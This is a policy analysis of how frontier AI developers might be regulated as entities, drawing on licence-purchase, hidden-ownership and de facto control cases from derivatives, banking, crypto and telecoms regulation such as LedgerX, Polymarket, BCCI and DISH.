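Even a government with control over chips and markets must decide whom its rules cover. Most proposals have used a compute threshold for each model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large developers instead, with duties that cover their work as a whole.

One of their reasons is that models change too fast. SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. In September of that year OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by using more computation when it was run, and a smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the threshold. The bill never became law, so OpenAI had no need to avoid it and produced o1-mini through ordinary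 engineering. A company trying to stay below a threshold could presumably do more.

Ball (2025) observes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers update their models almost weekly and may one day let them learn continuously, which makes it hard to say when one model ends and another begins. Companies are easier to identify, and lawyers have centuries of practice with them.

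Ball and Ramakrishnan also want the law to cover risks that do not come from any single model. A developer might fail to protect an important research secret from foreign spies, hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or run hundreds of small models together, each below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier AI with banking, where a failure inside the firm can make a safe product dangerous overnight. They contrast it with drugs, which regulators can assess one at a time because a drug does not change after it leaves the factory.

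Their sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration, and a legislature could instead count only spending on computing power. Under this law, Corvid would gain nothing by replacing one large model with five smaller ones, because the money spent on all five would count. Corvid would also have to report major new capabilities at regular intervals, whether or not it called them a new model.

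This deals with redesign, but it may make buying a licence more attractive, because a company-wide licence would also cover whatever Corvid developed next inside Pell. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not specifically propose a licence, and they leave open how strict the duties should be. A legislature that combined their trigger with a licence would need a strong rule on changes of control.

Basing a rule's trigger on the company also gives the company a reason to restructure. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that a developer might divide its research spending among several firms, but answer that courts and regulators already have ways to treat connected firms as one. The Atlantic Council raises a similar problem with export controls. It argues that restrictions on named companies stay fixed while corporate structures change, and recommends covering subsidiaries, resellers and investors too. Restructuring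 is a bigger problem for a list of names than for a spending trigger, which also covers new companies that spend enough.

Ball and Ramakrishnan are more worried that their rule would cover too few developers. If dangerous capabilities became cheap, small companies well behind the frontier could cause great harm while spending far less than $1 billion. They admit they have no very good answer. They would still regulate the leading developers, since new dangers are likely to appear among them first, and would invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure from everyone else.

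A law can also combine the two kinds of trigger. California's SB 53 mostly applies only when a model exceeds 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and its developer is large enough. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek's latest models at the time fell below the compute threshold. According to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold and covers only developers that have spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. A firm can escape a law that requires both conditions by avoiding either one. A law that applied when either condition was met would force the firm to avoid both, but it would also reach many more companies.

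### Where the two views part

The disagreement comes down to seven questions, and banking, derivatives, crypto, radio and telecoms offer evidence on most of them.

1. **Can a firm get a licence by buying the company that holds it?** This depends on whether the regulator can review the buyer before control passes, and whether it ever refuses.
2. **Can the real owner stay hidden, or a large firm pass as a small one?** Entity-based rules and the American chip rule both require officials to find out who controls whom.
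3. **Can a firm choose the most lenient regulator in a shared market?** With passporting, one weak authority might be enough.
4. **Can a firm serve a country's customers from outside it?** Hadfield expects buyers to help with enforcement, while Nussbaum expects the seller to be out of reach.
5. **Can a developer move?** Belfield thinks that a haven would run short of chips, and some writers doubt that American developers could leave at all. Human Progress thinks several countries would be glad to have them.
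6. **Can a developer stay under a compute threshold?** It might do so by training differently, or by relying on computation that the law does not count.
7. **Can a customer satisfy a KYC rule for compute on paper?** A cloud provider may collect every document that the rule requires and still not know who is using its machines.

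## Can a firm get a licence by buying the company that holds it?

A firm can get a licence this way in American derivatives markets, and several have done so openly since 2025. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as the price of wheat or the result of an election. An exchange that offers derivatives to the American public needs a licence from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). A company that wants to run such an exchange can apply for a licence, which has often taken years, or buy an exchange that already has one.

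### Notice after the deal is signed

An exchange must notify the CFTC of any transaction that transfers 10 per cent or more of its equity. *Strategic Considerations for Transactions Involving CFTC-Registered Entities*, a 2025 guide for buyers by Kulkin, O’Flynn and Nathanson, puts the deadline at ten business days after the exchange commits to the transfer. The buyer and seller can so sign first and tell the regulator afterwards, and the rule gives the CFTC no power to approve or reject the buyer. For swap execution facilities, the platforms on which firms trade swaps, the duty applies only to transfers of 50 per cent or more.

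Clearinghouses stand between the two sides of a trade and pay if one side defaults. They must report a change of ownership three months ahead, unless they could not reasonably have known of it by then. This gives the CFTC time to ask questions, but the clearinghouse still only has to give notice, not get approval. If an exchange breaks the rules under its new owner, the CFTC can suspend or revoke its licence, but by then the new owner is already running the exchange.

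Practice is somewhat stricter than the rule. Kulkin and colleagues advise buyers to approach the regulator early in negotiations, and a buyer that plans to run a regulated business for years has good reason to do so.

### What happened to LedgerX

FTX, a crypto exchange with a parent company organised outside the United States, obtained US licences by buying a company that held them. In October 2021 its US affiliate acquired LedgerX, which the CFTC had licensed as an exchange, a swap facility and a clearinghouse. FTX and more than 100 affiliates filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022.

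In *Mitigating Crypto-Crises* (2023), Kristin Johnson, a law professor who was then a CFTC commissioner, asked Congress to let the Commission investigate any firm outside its supervision that wanted to buy 10 per cent or more of an exchange or clearinghouse. She granted that informal pressure had worked in several recent purchases, but doubted that "moral suasion" would be enough in the hard cases.

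A year later the CFTC proposed to improve the notices without giving itself an approval power, and Commissioner Johnson voted against the proposal. In *Statement of Commissioner Johnson* (2024), she observed that companies with no history in derivatives, and little evidence of sound management, were buying licensed firms or trying to. Some might find this cheaper than applying for a licence. Her proposed test was whether the CFTC could be confident that it would have licensed the buyer if the buyer had applied. She believed the CFTC already had an inherent right to object when a sale would put an exchange in breach of the law, but she wanted the rule to state that right to remove any doubt.

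LedgerX itself is the best evidence against her view, because it stayed out of the bankruptcy when its owner collapsed. Johnson said that LedgerX had to hold enough working capital for an orderly closure, and that CFTC staff were in daily contact with the company and its banks to account for all its customers' money. This suggests that close supervision of the licensed company can protect the public even from a very bad owner.

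Two things weaken the reply. First, many of LedgerX's protections came from the terms of its own licence and from CFTC practice, so another exchange might not have had them. Second, FTX had asked the CFTC to let LedgerX clear trades made with borrowed money directly for customers, without a broker in between, but FTX failed before the Commission decided, and LedgerX withdrew the request. Although FTX could buy the licence without permission, it needed the CFTC's approval to widen what the licence allowed. If the CFTC had given that approval in the spring of 2022, the collapse might have tested LedgerX much harder.

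### A price for exchange licences

The next buyers came from prediction markets, where customers trade contracts on the outcome of events. Polymarket, the best known, had left the American market in 2022 under a settlement with the CFTC, which objected that it was operating without a licence. According to Axios' *Polymarket to return to U.S. after acquisition*, the authorities later investigated whether it was still accepting American customers and closed the investigations in July 2025.

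On 9 July 2025 the CFTC approved a little-known exchange called QCX. Twelve days later, Polymarket announced that it had bought QCX's business, known as QCEX, together with a clearinghouse, for $112 million. Morris (2025), in *Polymarket says it is returning to the U.S. ‘in the near future’*, reported that Polymarket presented the purchase as its way back to American customers.

QCX had had little time to do business, so its licences must account for much of the price. After the purchase, Polymarket still had to go to the CFTC for an amended licence to let customers trade through brokers, which it obtained in November 2025. The CFTC could have made this difficult but evidently did not want to.

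Others followed. *Prediction Market Race Has Created A $100M Market For This License* (Smiley, 2025) collects the prices paid in 2025. Two sports companies bought exchanges in 2026.

| Buyer | Licensed business | Announced | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | QCEX | July 2025 | $112 million |
| Kraken | Small Exchange | October 2025 | $100 million in shares |
| DraftKings | Railbird | October 2025 | $50 million, plus up to $200 million if it meets targets |
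| Robinhood and Susquehanna | MIAXdx (90 per cent) | November 2025 | Under $100 million |
| Underdog | Exchange and clearinghouse owned by Aristotle | March 2026 | Undisclosed |
| Fanatics | Water Street Labs and CX Clearinghouse | July 2026 | Not announced |

After FTX went bankrupt, its estate sold LedgerX for about $50 million to Miami International Holdings, which renamed it MIAXdx. Robinhood and the trading firm Susquehanna then bought 90 per cent of it. The same licences thus went to three successive owners in a little over four years.

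Underdog, which runs fantasy sports games, bought Aristotle's derivatives exchange, which lets it list and clear sports contracts itself (Bloomberg Government, *Fantasy Sports Firm Underdog Acquires Derivatives Exchange*, 2026). The CFTC had approved the exchange only the previous September, Front Office Sports reported. Fanatics, which sells sports clothing and takes bets, agreed on 27 July to buy an exchange and clearinghouse from the brokerage BGC (Edelstein, *Fanatics Buys DCM, DCO From BGC*, 2026). Fanatics announced that the deal would give it its own federally regulated exchange.

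Some of these companies were more than licensed shells. MIAXdx was already trading, and BGC's businesses belonged to an established broker. Quanta Exchange was closer to a shell. O'Boyle (2026), in *Court Filing Claims Fanatics Is Buying A DCM*, found that Quanta had won approval the previous summer but had not registered any contracts by February 2026. Its website had only a home page and a contact form. O'Boyle thought it was the most obvious target for a buyer, though nothing showed that its owners had planned to sell from the start.

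Firms can also bring their customers to a licence holder without buying it. Underdog and Fanatics first offered contracts through Crypto.com, which has its own exchange, and Robinhood did the same through Kalshi. DraftKings launched its prediction service through the exchange group CME even though it had already bought Railbird. Ownership of the licence holder does not change, so even a strict rule on purchases would not cover these arrangements.

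Many companies have applied for a licence instead of buying a company that holds one. Novig, a sports prediction market, got its approval that way, as did the crypto company Gemini. Gemini applied in March 2020 and was approved in December 2025, according to Speizman's *Digital Asset Exchange Receives CFTC Approval for US Prediction Markets*. Xchange Alpha got its licence in January 2026, 203 days after applying, by O'Boyle's count. KPMG, the consultancy, counted 17 applications since early 2025, of which the CFTC had approved seven. Cleary Gottlieb's *Prediction Markets for Those Who Don’t Predict (and Those Who Do)* put the number pending at more than a dozen.

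So the purchases do not prove that the buyers were unsuitable firms that could never have got a licence by applying. Polymarket might well have got one from the CFTC of 2025 if it had waited. Buying a licence let it enter the market sooner, at a time when rivals were signing up customers every week. If most applications took 203 days, licences would presumably sell for less.

### The rule in late 2026

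The CFTC has not closed the gap. Its 2024 proposal would have made exchanges give more information about ownership changes and certify that they still complied with the law. The Commission withdrew the proposal in September 2025, with acting chairman Caroline Pham casting the only vote (*Requirements for Designated Contract Markets and Swap Execution Facilities Regarding Governance*, 2025). It said that the industry was changing and that many exchanges belonged to large groups with their own governance standards. The second reason does not address Johnson's worry, which was about buyers without such standards.

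A new proposal in the summer of 2026, *Conflicts and Affiliations* (2026), covers exchanges that have the same owner as a firm trading on them. Such an exchange would need, for example, separate reporting lines for some staff and limits on sharing private information. The amendments it lists would not change the ownership notices, so the CFTC would have more control over what an owner does with an exchange but still would not control who owns it.

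Johnson had wanted Congress to add a review power to any new law on the CFTC's authority. The obvious bill to add it to, a crypto bill called the CLARITY Act, lost a Senate vote on 15 September 2026 (NPR, *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate*, 2026). The vote was 49 to 50 on a procedural motion, and EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in October.

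### Where the buyer has to ask first

Other financial regulators decide before a sale whether to allow it. Johnson cited two American examples. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, can reject anyone who seeks control of one. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, requires its members to apply for approval before a 25 per cent change in ownership.

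LendingClub, for example, arranged personal loans online but had no banking licence, so a partner bank issued the loans. In February 2020 it agreed to buy Radius, an internet bank in Boston, for $185 million. Radius was a real business with deposits rather than a shell, but LendingClub also wanted its licence.

The purchase took nearly a year and was completed on 1 February 2021. LendingClub needed the Federal Reserve's approval to become a bank holding company, and the OCC's approval to turn Radius into a national bank. The Chinese investment group Shanda held about 22 per cent of LendingClub, and such a large voting stake could have made Shanda subject to bank regulation, so it exchanged its shares for non-voting ones. The OCC also required the new bank to hold capital of at least 11 per cent for its first three years, well above the ordinary minimum.

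This was still quicker than starting a bank. Varo, another financial technology company, spent about three years getting a national bank licence, which it received in July 2020. A purchase can therefore save time even when it needs prior approval. But LendingClub had to satisfy much the same authorities as a new applicant, and they could impose conditions while they could still block the purchase.

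Regulators seldom need to formally refuse a purchase. In February 2022 the Canadian bank TD agreed to buy First Horizon, a bank in Tennessee, for $13.4 billion. TD dropped the deal in May 2023 because it did not know when, or whether, American regulators would approve it. The next year TD pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money. A count of official refusals would not include this deal, or unsuitable buyers who never made an offer.

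Approval also depends on the regulator knowing who the buyer is. In the 1980s, the international bank BCCI hid its acquisitions of American banks from regulators by using front men.

#### Britain closes a gap in two stages

British crypto firms have had to register with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) under the money-laundering rules since January 2020. At first the FCA vetted a firm's owners when the firm applied but could not block a later sale. If an unsuitable person bought the firm, the FCA could suspend or cancel its registration afterwards. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission is in roughly the same position today.

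In August 2022 the government began requiring buyers of crypto firms to notify the FCA before taking control, and barred them from completing the purchase if the FCA objected. The threshold for control was a 25 per cent stake, compared with the usual 10 per cent in British finance. Four investors with 24 per cent each could own nearly all of a firm without any of them reaching the threshold, although the law also covered buyers with significant influence. The threshold fell to 10 per cent in June 2026.

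For about two and a half years, a buyer could acquire a registered British crypto firm without the vetting that a new applicant faced. The government fixed the problem by copying a procedure that already existed for banks and insurers. A legislature writing AI rules could include a similar procedure from the start.

#### The European version

The EU's crypto law, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), had such a procedure from the beginning. Under Article 83, anyone planning to acquire 10 per cent or more of a licensed crypto service provider must first notify the national regulator. The buyer must notify again before reaching 20, 30 or 50 per cent, or before making the provider its subsidiary. The regulator has 60 working days to decide and can pause this period once while it waits for more information.

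Under Article 84, the regulator examines the buyer's reputation and finances, the people who would run the business, whether the provider could keep complying with the law, and any reasonable suspicion of money laundering. It can oppose the purchase only on these grounds or because the buyer's information is incomplete. It may not consider whether the market needs the deal. These limits protect buyers from arbitrary decisions, but they also prevent the regulator from refusing a buyer for a reason the legislature did not foresee.

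### One purchase under each rule

Suppose for now that Corvid is a finance company instead of an AI developer. It considers buying 15 per cent of Pell, the licensed shell, then decides to buy all of it. Corvid signs the contract and files complete papers on Monday 1 March 2027.

If Pell is an American derivatives exchange, Corvid can take over that afternoon, and the CFTC may not hear of it until 15 March. If Pell is a clearinghouse and reports the sale on the day of signing, Corvid would normally have to wait until 1 June. If Pell is a crypto firm in Britain, the FCA has until late May to decide. If it is a crypto firm in the EU, the decision is due at about the same time, or in early July if the regulator pauses its review for the full 30 working days allowed for an unregulated buyer.

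Buying a bank would take longest. The Federal Reserve has 91 days to act once it has a complete application, so its deadline would be 31 May, but regulators can ask questions for months before they accept an application as complete. Corvid would get its bank in mid-February 2028 if it moved at LendingClub's pace. But it probably couldn't buy one, because it is an AI developer and American law largely confines companies that control banks to financial business.

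| Type of firm bought | First threshold | Regulator's role | Waiting time | If the buyer goes ahead regardless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US derivatives exchange | 10% | Receives notice | None | No consent to breach; the exchange can lose its licence if it stops complying |
| US clearinghouse | 10% | Receives notice | Three months, normally | As for an exchange |
| US bank | Usually 10%; 25% always counts as control | Can refuse | 60 to 91 days formally; LendingClub took almost a year | Daily fines; up to a year in prison for knowingly breaking the holding company law |
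| UK crypto firm, before August 2022 | None for approval | Could act afterwards | None | The FCA could suspend or cancel registration |
| UK crypto firm, August 2022 to June 2026 | 25% | Can refuse | 60 working days | A criminal offence |
| UK crypto firm, since June 2026 | 10% | Can refuse | 60 working days | A criminal offence |
| EU crypto service provider | 10% | Can refuse | 60 working days, plus a pause of up to 30 | Maximum fines for companies of at least €5 million or 5% of turnover |

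Whether Corvid needs consent for the 15 per cent stake depends on the first threshold. Until June 2026, it could have bought that stake in a British crypto firm without asking for consent, provided it gained no significant influence, but in the EU it would have needed consent.

Requiring the regulator's approval before a purchase works mainly by keeping out unqualified companies, which gain nothing by paying for a licence they will not be allowed to control. A qualified company still has a reason to buy, because a purchase with a three-month review is nine months faster than waiting a year for a new licence.

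In all the regimes with prior approval, the buyer can normally go ahead if the authority does not object before its deadline. This rule stops officials from blocking a sale by doing nothing, but a new AI regulator with too few people who understand frontier models could approve buyers by default.

### A purchase that the regulator welcomed

Some such purchases do not frustrate the regulator. Fleet Call, an American company founded in 1987, bought 74 providers of dispatch radio, which taxi and delivery companies used to talk to their drivers. Each provider had the right to use a few radio channels in some area. Nobody thought these channels very valuable, because the old equipment could carry only a limited number of conversations.

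Fleet Call saw that the same channels could serve many more users if it switched to digital equipment and used lower-powered transmitters that reused each frequency in different parts of a city. The result would be much like a cellular telephone network. A company could not simply apply to build one, because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had licensed only two cellular carriers in each market, and those licences had become very expensive.

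American communications law has long required the FCC's consent before anyone transfers a radio licence or control of the company that holds it, so the regulator could follow Fleet Call's purchases as they happened. Fleet Call could acquire the dispatch licences, but their conditions on how and when holders had to build did not suit a new digital network. In April 1990 it asked the FCC to relax those conditions in six large markets, including New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. Cellular companies objected, but the FCC agreed in February 1991, largely because it wanted more competition for the two incumbents.

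Fleet Call renamed itself Nextel in 1993 and became a national carrier. For a while it faced lighter regulation than its rivals, because the law classed dispatch radio as a private service and cellular as a public one. Congress ended most of that advantage in 1993 by putting both in a single category of commercial mobile services, with a three-year transition for firms such as Nextel.

The FCC made two decisions, one about who could own the licences and another about what the owner could do with them. In the LedgerX case, the CFTC had only the second power. It could not vet FTX as a buyer, but it did control the new business that FTX wanted. A regulator with both powers has the most control, though it may use them to let the buyer in. The CFTC would probably have consented to Polymarket's purchase if the law had required it to decide, because it had just closed its investigation and was approving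 new exchanges. The American purchases therefore show that a firm can get a licence by buying the company that holds it when the law requires only notice of the sale, but they are weak evidence about how many buyers a stricter rule would have kept out.

### Selling an AI developer

No AI law in force requires an AI safety regulator to approve the sale of a developer. Under the laws in California, New York and the EU, who owes the legal duties after a sale depends on what the buyer acquires.

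If Corvid buys Pell's shares, Pell remains the same company with the same duties. If Corvid buys only the model weights, it is less clear whether Corvid takes on those duties. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A company that bought finished weights and ran them without further training would arguably fall outside that definition. In finance, a buyer purchases the shares in order to keep the licence, but a buyer who wants to avoid a frontier developer's duties has reason to purchase only the weights.

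SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer. This rule is aimed at theft and leaks. It does not restrict a sale that the developer's board has approved, because that transfer is authorised.

New York comes closest to a notice rule. Large developers must file a registration with the state that covers their ownership, and renew it when the ownership changes. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature first passed, in June 2025, treated anyone who received the full intellectual property rights in a frontier model as its developer from then on. Amendments later brought the Act much closer to California's. The earlier clause was a neat solution to the problem of finished weights, and other legislatures could copy it in a sentence.

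Under the EU AI Act, a company that bought a general-purpose model and kept selling it in Europe under its own name would probably count as the provider and have to meet the provider's obligations. The Act has no procedure for vetting the buyer.

The question arises more directly under the American licensing bills. The MONITOR Act would require approval for each advanced model, so a shell company with one approved model would be worth little beyond that model. If a legislature licensed whole companies instead, it would need to decide whether a licence remains valid after a change of control. The FRONTIER Act would license verifiers, so the main concern there is that a developer, or one of its large investors, could buy a verifier. The CFTC deals with a similar conflict of interest when a trading firm and the exchange that polices it share an owner.

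Some general laws already apply. Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 requires a buyer to get the government's approval before taking more than 25 per cent of a company that does certain kinds of AI work. A sale completed without approval is legally void, which is a harsher consequence than any in the table above, and the buyer also risks a fine or prison. The Act covers both British and foreign buyers. The American committee on foreign investment, CFIUS, can block purchases only by foreign buyers, so it could not stop one Californian company from buying another. Officials applying these laws assess whether a sale threatens national security, not whether the buyer can test a model properly, although they might treat a serious safety failure as a security matter.

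Competition authorities also review large sales, and the important parts of an AI company can easily move to another firm without a sale of its shares. In March 2024, for example, Microsoft hired two of the founders and most of the staff of Inflection, a developer of large models. It reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly for the right to use Inflection's models. Inflection remained a separate company. That September, Britain's competition authority decided that the arrangement counted as a merger, but cleared it.

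Under an AI licensing law, a deal like this would leave the licence with the seller, which would have few people left to use it. Pell became a shell in the same way. The owners could then sell the company, along with its licence, to someone else. A licence that lapsed when the holder lost its key staff would prevent this second sale. American states similarly require lenders to employ a responsible person.

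The chip export rule that President Trump scrapped in 2025 would also have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. That rule, like the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, restricted where a model went and who could use it, so a sale between two American companies would not normally have come under either.

The comparison with LedgerX fails here because a frontier model is a file that can be copied. LedgerX's customers were safe partly because their money stayed inside the licensed company, where officials could count it each day, and it was still there when FTX failed. Once Corvid controls Pell, its engineers can copy the model's weights to another company's computers in hours, and the copy will remain even if a regulator revokes Pell's licence a month later. An exchange regulator that learns of a bad owner two weeks late may still be able to protect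 the customers, but an AI regulator may by then be too late to stop the weights from being copied.

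## Can the real owner stay hidden, or a large firm pass as a small one?

A regulator can refuse an unsuitable buyer only if it knows who the buyer is. When the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) set out to buy an American banking group in 1977, the Federal Reserve could already refuse any company that wanted control of one. BCCI expected a refusal, so it bought the group in other people's names.

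### A bank that no country supervised

According to GAO's *Foreign Bank* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors, BCCI consisted of a Luxembourg holding company with two banks, one chartered in Luxembourg and the other in the Cayman Islands. Its managers ran the group from London until 1990, when they moved to Abu Dhabi. By July 1991 it operated in more than 69 countries and had over a million depositors.

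Each authority had a reason to leave the supervision of BCCI to someone else. Luxembourg did not supervise holding companies, and BCCI did its banking elsewhere. The Cayman Islands did not regulate the banks they licensed, according to *The Regulators*, a chapter of the US Senate's report on BCCI. The Bank of England regarded BCCI as a foreign bank that Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands were responsible for. Until 1987, no single outside auditor covered the whole group either. Its managers could take a transaction off one subsidiary's books when it suited them and record it in another country.

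In 1988 supervisors from four European countries formed a "college" to share what they knew about BCCI, but the college had no authority over BCCI as a whole. Federal Reserve officials were first invited to observe in July 1991, the month authorities began closing the bank.

American officials had noticed the problem much earlier. In the 1970s, a young man with little money of his own applied to take over a New York bank. John Heimann, then New York State's chief bank regulator, found that BCCI was behind the bid. BCCI had no central regulator and no consolidated accounts, so Heimann could not work out its financial position, and he stopped the application.

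### Four buyers with just under 5 per cent each

BCCI's next target was Financial General Bankshares, a Washington company that owned banks in several states. Between December 1977 and February 1978, BCCI bought almost 20 per cent of the company's voting shares in the names of four clients, each with slightly less than 5 per cent. A BCCI officer told BCCI's founder, Agha Hasan Abedi, that each stake had to stay below 5 per cent, presumably to avoid the duties that applied to larger shareholders. He also warned that BCCI's name must not appear as the source of most of the money.

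The clients formed Credit and Commerce American Holdings (CCAH), which asked the Federal Reserve in 1980 for permission to buy the whole group. CCAH promised that BCCI would own no part of it, that BCCI was not paying for anyone's shares, and that no shareholder was secretly acting for BCCI. The Federal Reserve approved the purchase in 1981. CCAH completed it in April 1982 and renamed the group First American.

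All of those promises were false. The Federal Reserve (1991) described the typical arrangement in charges announced on 29 July 1991. BCCI lent a client the money for the shares and agreed in a side letter that the client need not repay it. The client signed share transfers with the buyer's name left blank and gave BCCI the power to vote and sell the shares. BCCI kept any profit, covered any loss and paid the client a fee. The client appeared on the register as a wealthy investor but had no money at risk.

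BCCI controlled at least 25 per cent of CCAH when the purchase went through and about 60 per cent by 1991. It also secretly gained control of the National Bank of Georgia and Independence Bank in California.

*The Regulators* concludes that in 1981 the Federal Reserve had substantial circumstantial evidence that BCCI was behind the purchase. It relied instead on CCAH's assurances, the lack of objections from the CIA and the State Department, and the reputation of BCCI's lawyers, above all the former defence secretary Clark Clifford. The OCC, which supervises national banks, had further reports about BCCI's use of nominees (people who hold shares for someone else) but inadvertently failed to pass them on. In 1985 and 1986 the CIA told the Treasury that BCCI owned First American, but the Treasury did not tell the Federal Reserve.

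The Federal Reserve had also agreed that BCCI could advise CCAH's shareholders and pass information to them. This gave BCCI an innocent explanation for its frequent contact with a bank it was not supposed to own.

BCCI's large loans to CCAH's shareholders, secured by their CCAH shares, eventually exposed the scheme. BCCI's auditor became concerned about the loans during its 1988 audit, and in November 1990 it gained access to files in Abu Dhabi that contained the nominee agreements. Robert Morgenthau, the Manhattan district attorney, was investigating BCCI separately and alerted the Federal Reserve to the loans. The Federal Reserve obtained one of the auditor's reports in December 1990 and opened a formal investigation the next month. According to *The Regulators*, the Federal Reserve probably would not have learned of the loans without Morgenthau. It had asked the Bank of England about them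 in the spring of 1990, but the Bank withheld important information because it was trying to arrange a rescue of BCCI.

The 1991 charges included a $200 million penalty, and the Federal Reserve sought to bar nine people from American banking for life. In a plea agreement that December, BCCI's court-appointed liquidators admitted that its managers had secretly and fraudulently acquired the American banks.

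Clifford and his law partner Robert Altman, both directors of First American, said that BCCI had deceived them too. Prosecutors charged them in 1992. A jury acquitted Altman the next year, and Clifford was too ill to stand trial. A regulator that relies on a company to name its owners may therefore get a wrong answer even when the directors are honest, because they may not know who the owners are.

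The Federal Reserve supervised First American for nine years without knowing who owned it. GAO reported that special examinations had found no evidence that BCCI harmed First American's operations for its own benefit, but Independence Bank became insolvent and closed in January 1992.

### What the reforms required

BCCI had broken a law that already required approval, so a second approval rule would have added little. The reforms mainly dealt with the lack of any supervisor who could see the whole group.

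The United States acted first, with the Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act of December 1991. Until then, a foreign bank could open an office with a licence from a single state, largely without Federal Reserve oversight. The Act required the Federal Reserve's approval for new branches, agencies and representative offices. To open a branch or agency, a bank generally had to show that an authority in its home country supervised its worldwide business as a whole (consolidated supervision). Lenders also had to report loans secured by 25 per cent or more of an American bank's shares, the kind of loan BCCI had used to pay its nominees.

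In July 1992 the Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from major economies, adopted four minimum standards:

- A capable home authority should supervise every international banking group as a whole.
- A bank should get consent from both its home authority and the host country before it opens an office abroad.
- The home authority should have the right to collect information from the group's foreign offices.
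- A host country that finds these standards unmet may restrict the bank or keep it out.

The standards were not legally binding, but a country that ignored them risked having its banks turned away elsewhere.

The EU followed in June 1995 with what lawyers call the post-BCCI directive. It required a bank to have its head office and registered office in the same member state. Authorities had to refuse a licence if the bank's close links with other companies or people would prevent effective supervision. A close link meant control, or a holding of at least 20 per cent of the votes or capital. Auditors also had to report serious breaches to the supervisor.

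Under these rules, BCCI could not have kept a Luxembourg charter while its managers worked in London. One authority would have been responsible for all its books, including the loans to CCAH's shareholders. American officials could have refused it a branch simply because nobody supervised the Cayman bank.

The main advantage of the rules is that a regulator no longer has to prove who the hidden owner is. It can refuse a bank because the group's structure makes ownership impossible to check. The rules still don't guarantee that anyone will find a nominee. A bank willing to lie in 1980 would have lied on the new forms too, and a home supervisor can keep what it finds to itself, as the Bank of England did.

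Frontier AI laws have no equivalent rule. A developer could have its registered office in one country, its managers in another and its model weights in a third, as in Nussbaum's example of an offshore AI firm, and no AI authority would be responsible for the whole group. A licensing law could adopt the rule fairly easily by refusing a licence when the regulator cannot establish who controls the developer.

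### Two new firms and a $3.3 billion discount

DISH, an American satellite television company, was open about its part in the purchase it helped to finance, but argued that this part did not amount to control. Its arrangement relied on the wording of the rule, which makes it closer to avoision than BCCI's false statements, which were plain evasion.

In November 2014 the FCC began auctioning more than 1,600 licences to use radio frequencies for wireless services. It offered small businesses a discount, called a bidding credit. A company with average annual revenue of $15 million or less over the previous three years could take 25 per cent off its winning bids.

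Two of the largest winners, Northstar Wireless and SNR Wireless, were formed just in time to apply and together won 43.5 per cent of the licences. Neither had officers, directors or more than negligible revenue when it applied, as Judge Millett (2022) noted for a federal appeals court in *Northstar Wireless, LLC and SNR Wireless LicenseCo, LLC v. Federal Communications Commission*.

According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition*, filed at the Supreme Court in 2023, Northstar bid about $7.85 billion and claimed a credit of $1.96 billion, and SNR bid about $5.48 billion and claimed $1.37 billion. DISH owned 85 per cent of each company and supplied about 98 per cent of the money for their bids.

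To stop large companies from using small ones in this way, the FCC's rules count the revenue of any company that controls a bidder, whether legally or de facto, as the bidder's own. The two bidders described DISH's 85 per cent interest as "non-controlling" because separate managing owners formally ran each company. Neither counted DISH's revenue, which was about $13 billion a year, more than 800 times the limit. The discount therefore depended on whether DISH had de facto control.

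### The six-factor test

The FCC judges de facto control case by case, using six factors from its 1963 *Intermountain Microwave* decision. In August 2015 it found that DISH controlled both companies under all six factors. The table below summarises those findings and shows how the factors might apply to an AI developer. The example reuses the imaginary developer Corvid and the small laboratory Pell, which is now operating again, with Corvid as its main backer.

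| Factor | What the FCC found about DISH | What it might mean for Corvid and Pell |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the licensed facilities | DISH could dictate how the companies used their licences | Pell trains in a data centre that Corvid can switch off |
| Daily operation | DISH would build, manage and operate the networks | Corvid's engineers run Pell's training |
| Policy decisions | Contracts limited the companies' choices on new licences, construction and selling the business | Pell cannot release a model without Corvid's consent |
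| Staff | Paying anyone over $200,000 a year needed DISH's permission | Corvid approves senior appointments |
| Payment of bills | DISH paid for almost all the bids and promised future funding | Corvid lends Pell the cost of training |
| Profits | The companies had to repay billions to DISH before making any profit | Pell's income goes first to repaying Corvid |

An investor can have a say in a company without controlling it. *Baker Creek*, an earlier FCC staff decision, listed matters on which investors usually have a vote, such as issuing shares, taking on large debts and selling major assets. The FCC found that DISH's 19 investor protections went well beyond the usual ones. Because a national network costs so much to build, DISH's power over spending and borrowing gave it power over nearly everything else.

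As a separate reason for finding control, the FCC cited each bidder's put option, a right to make DISH buy it out at a guaranteed return. The option opened for 30 days at the end of the fifth year, just as FCC rules stopped requiring a small business to repay its discount if it sold its licences to a large one. A bidder was formally free to let the 30 days pass and remain independent, but it would then owe billions within two years and have no realistic way to pay, because DISH could prevent it from borrowing the money elsewhere.

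The FCC refused the credits. Northstar and SNR paid the full price for some licences and defaulted on the rest, which initially cost them about $515 million in default payments.

### A second attempt

In 2017 the appeals court agreed that DISH had de facto control of the companies. It also held that the FCC had not given them fair warning that they would have no chance to correct the problem, so it sent the case back to let them renegotiate.

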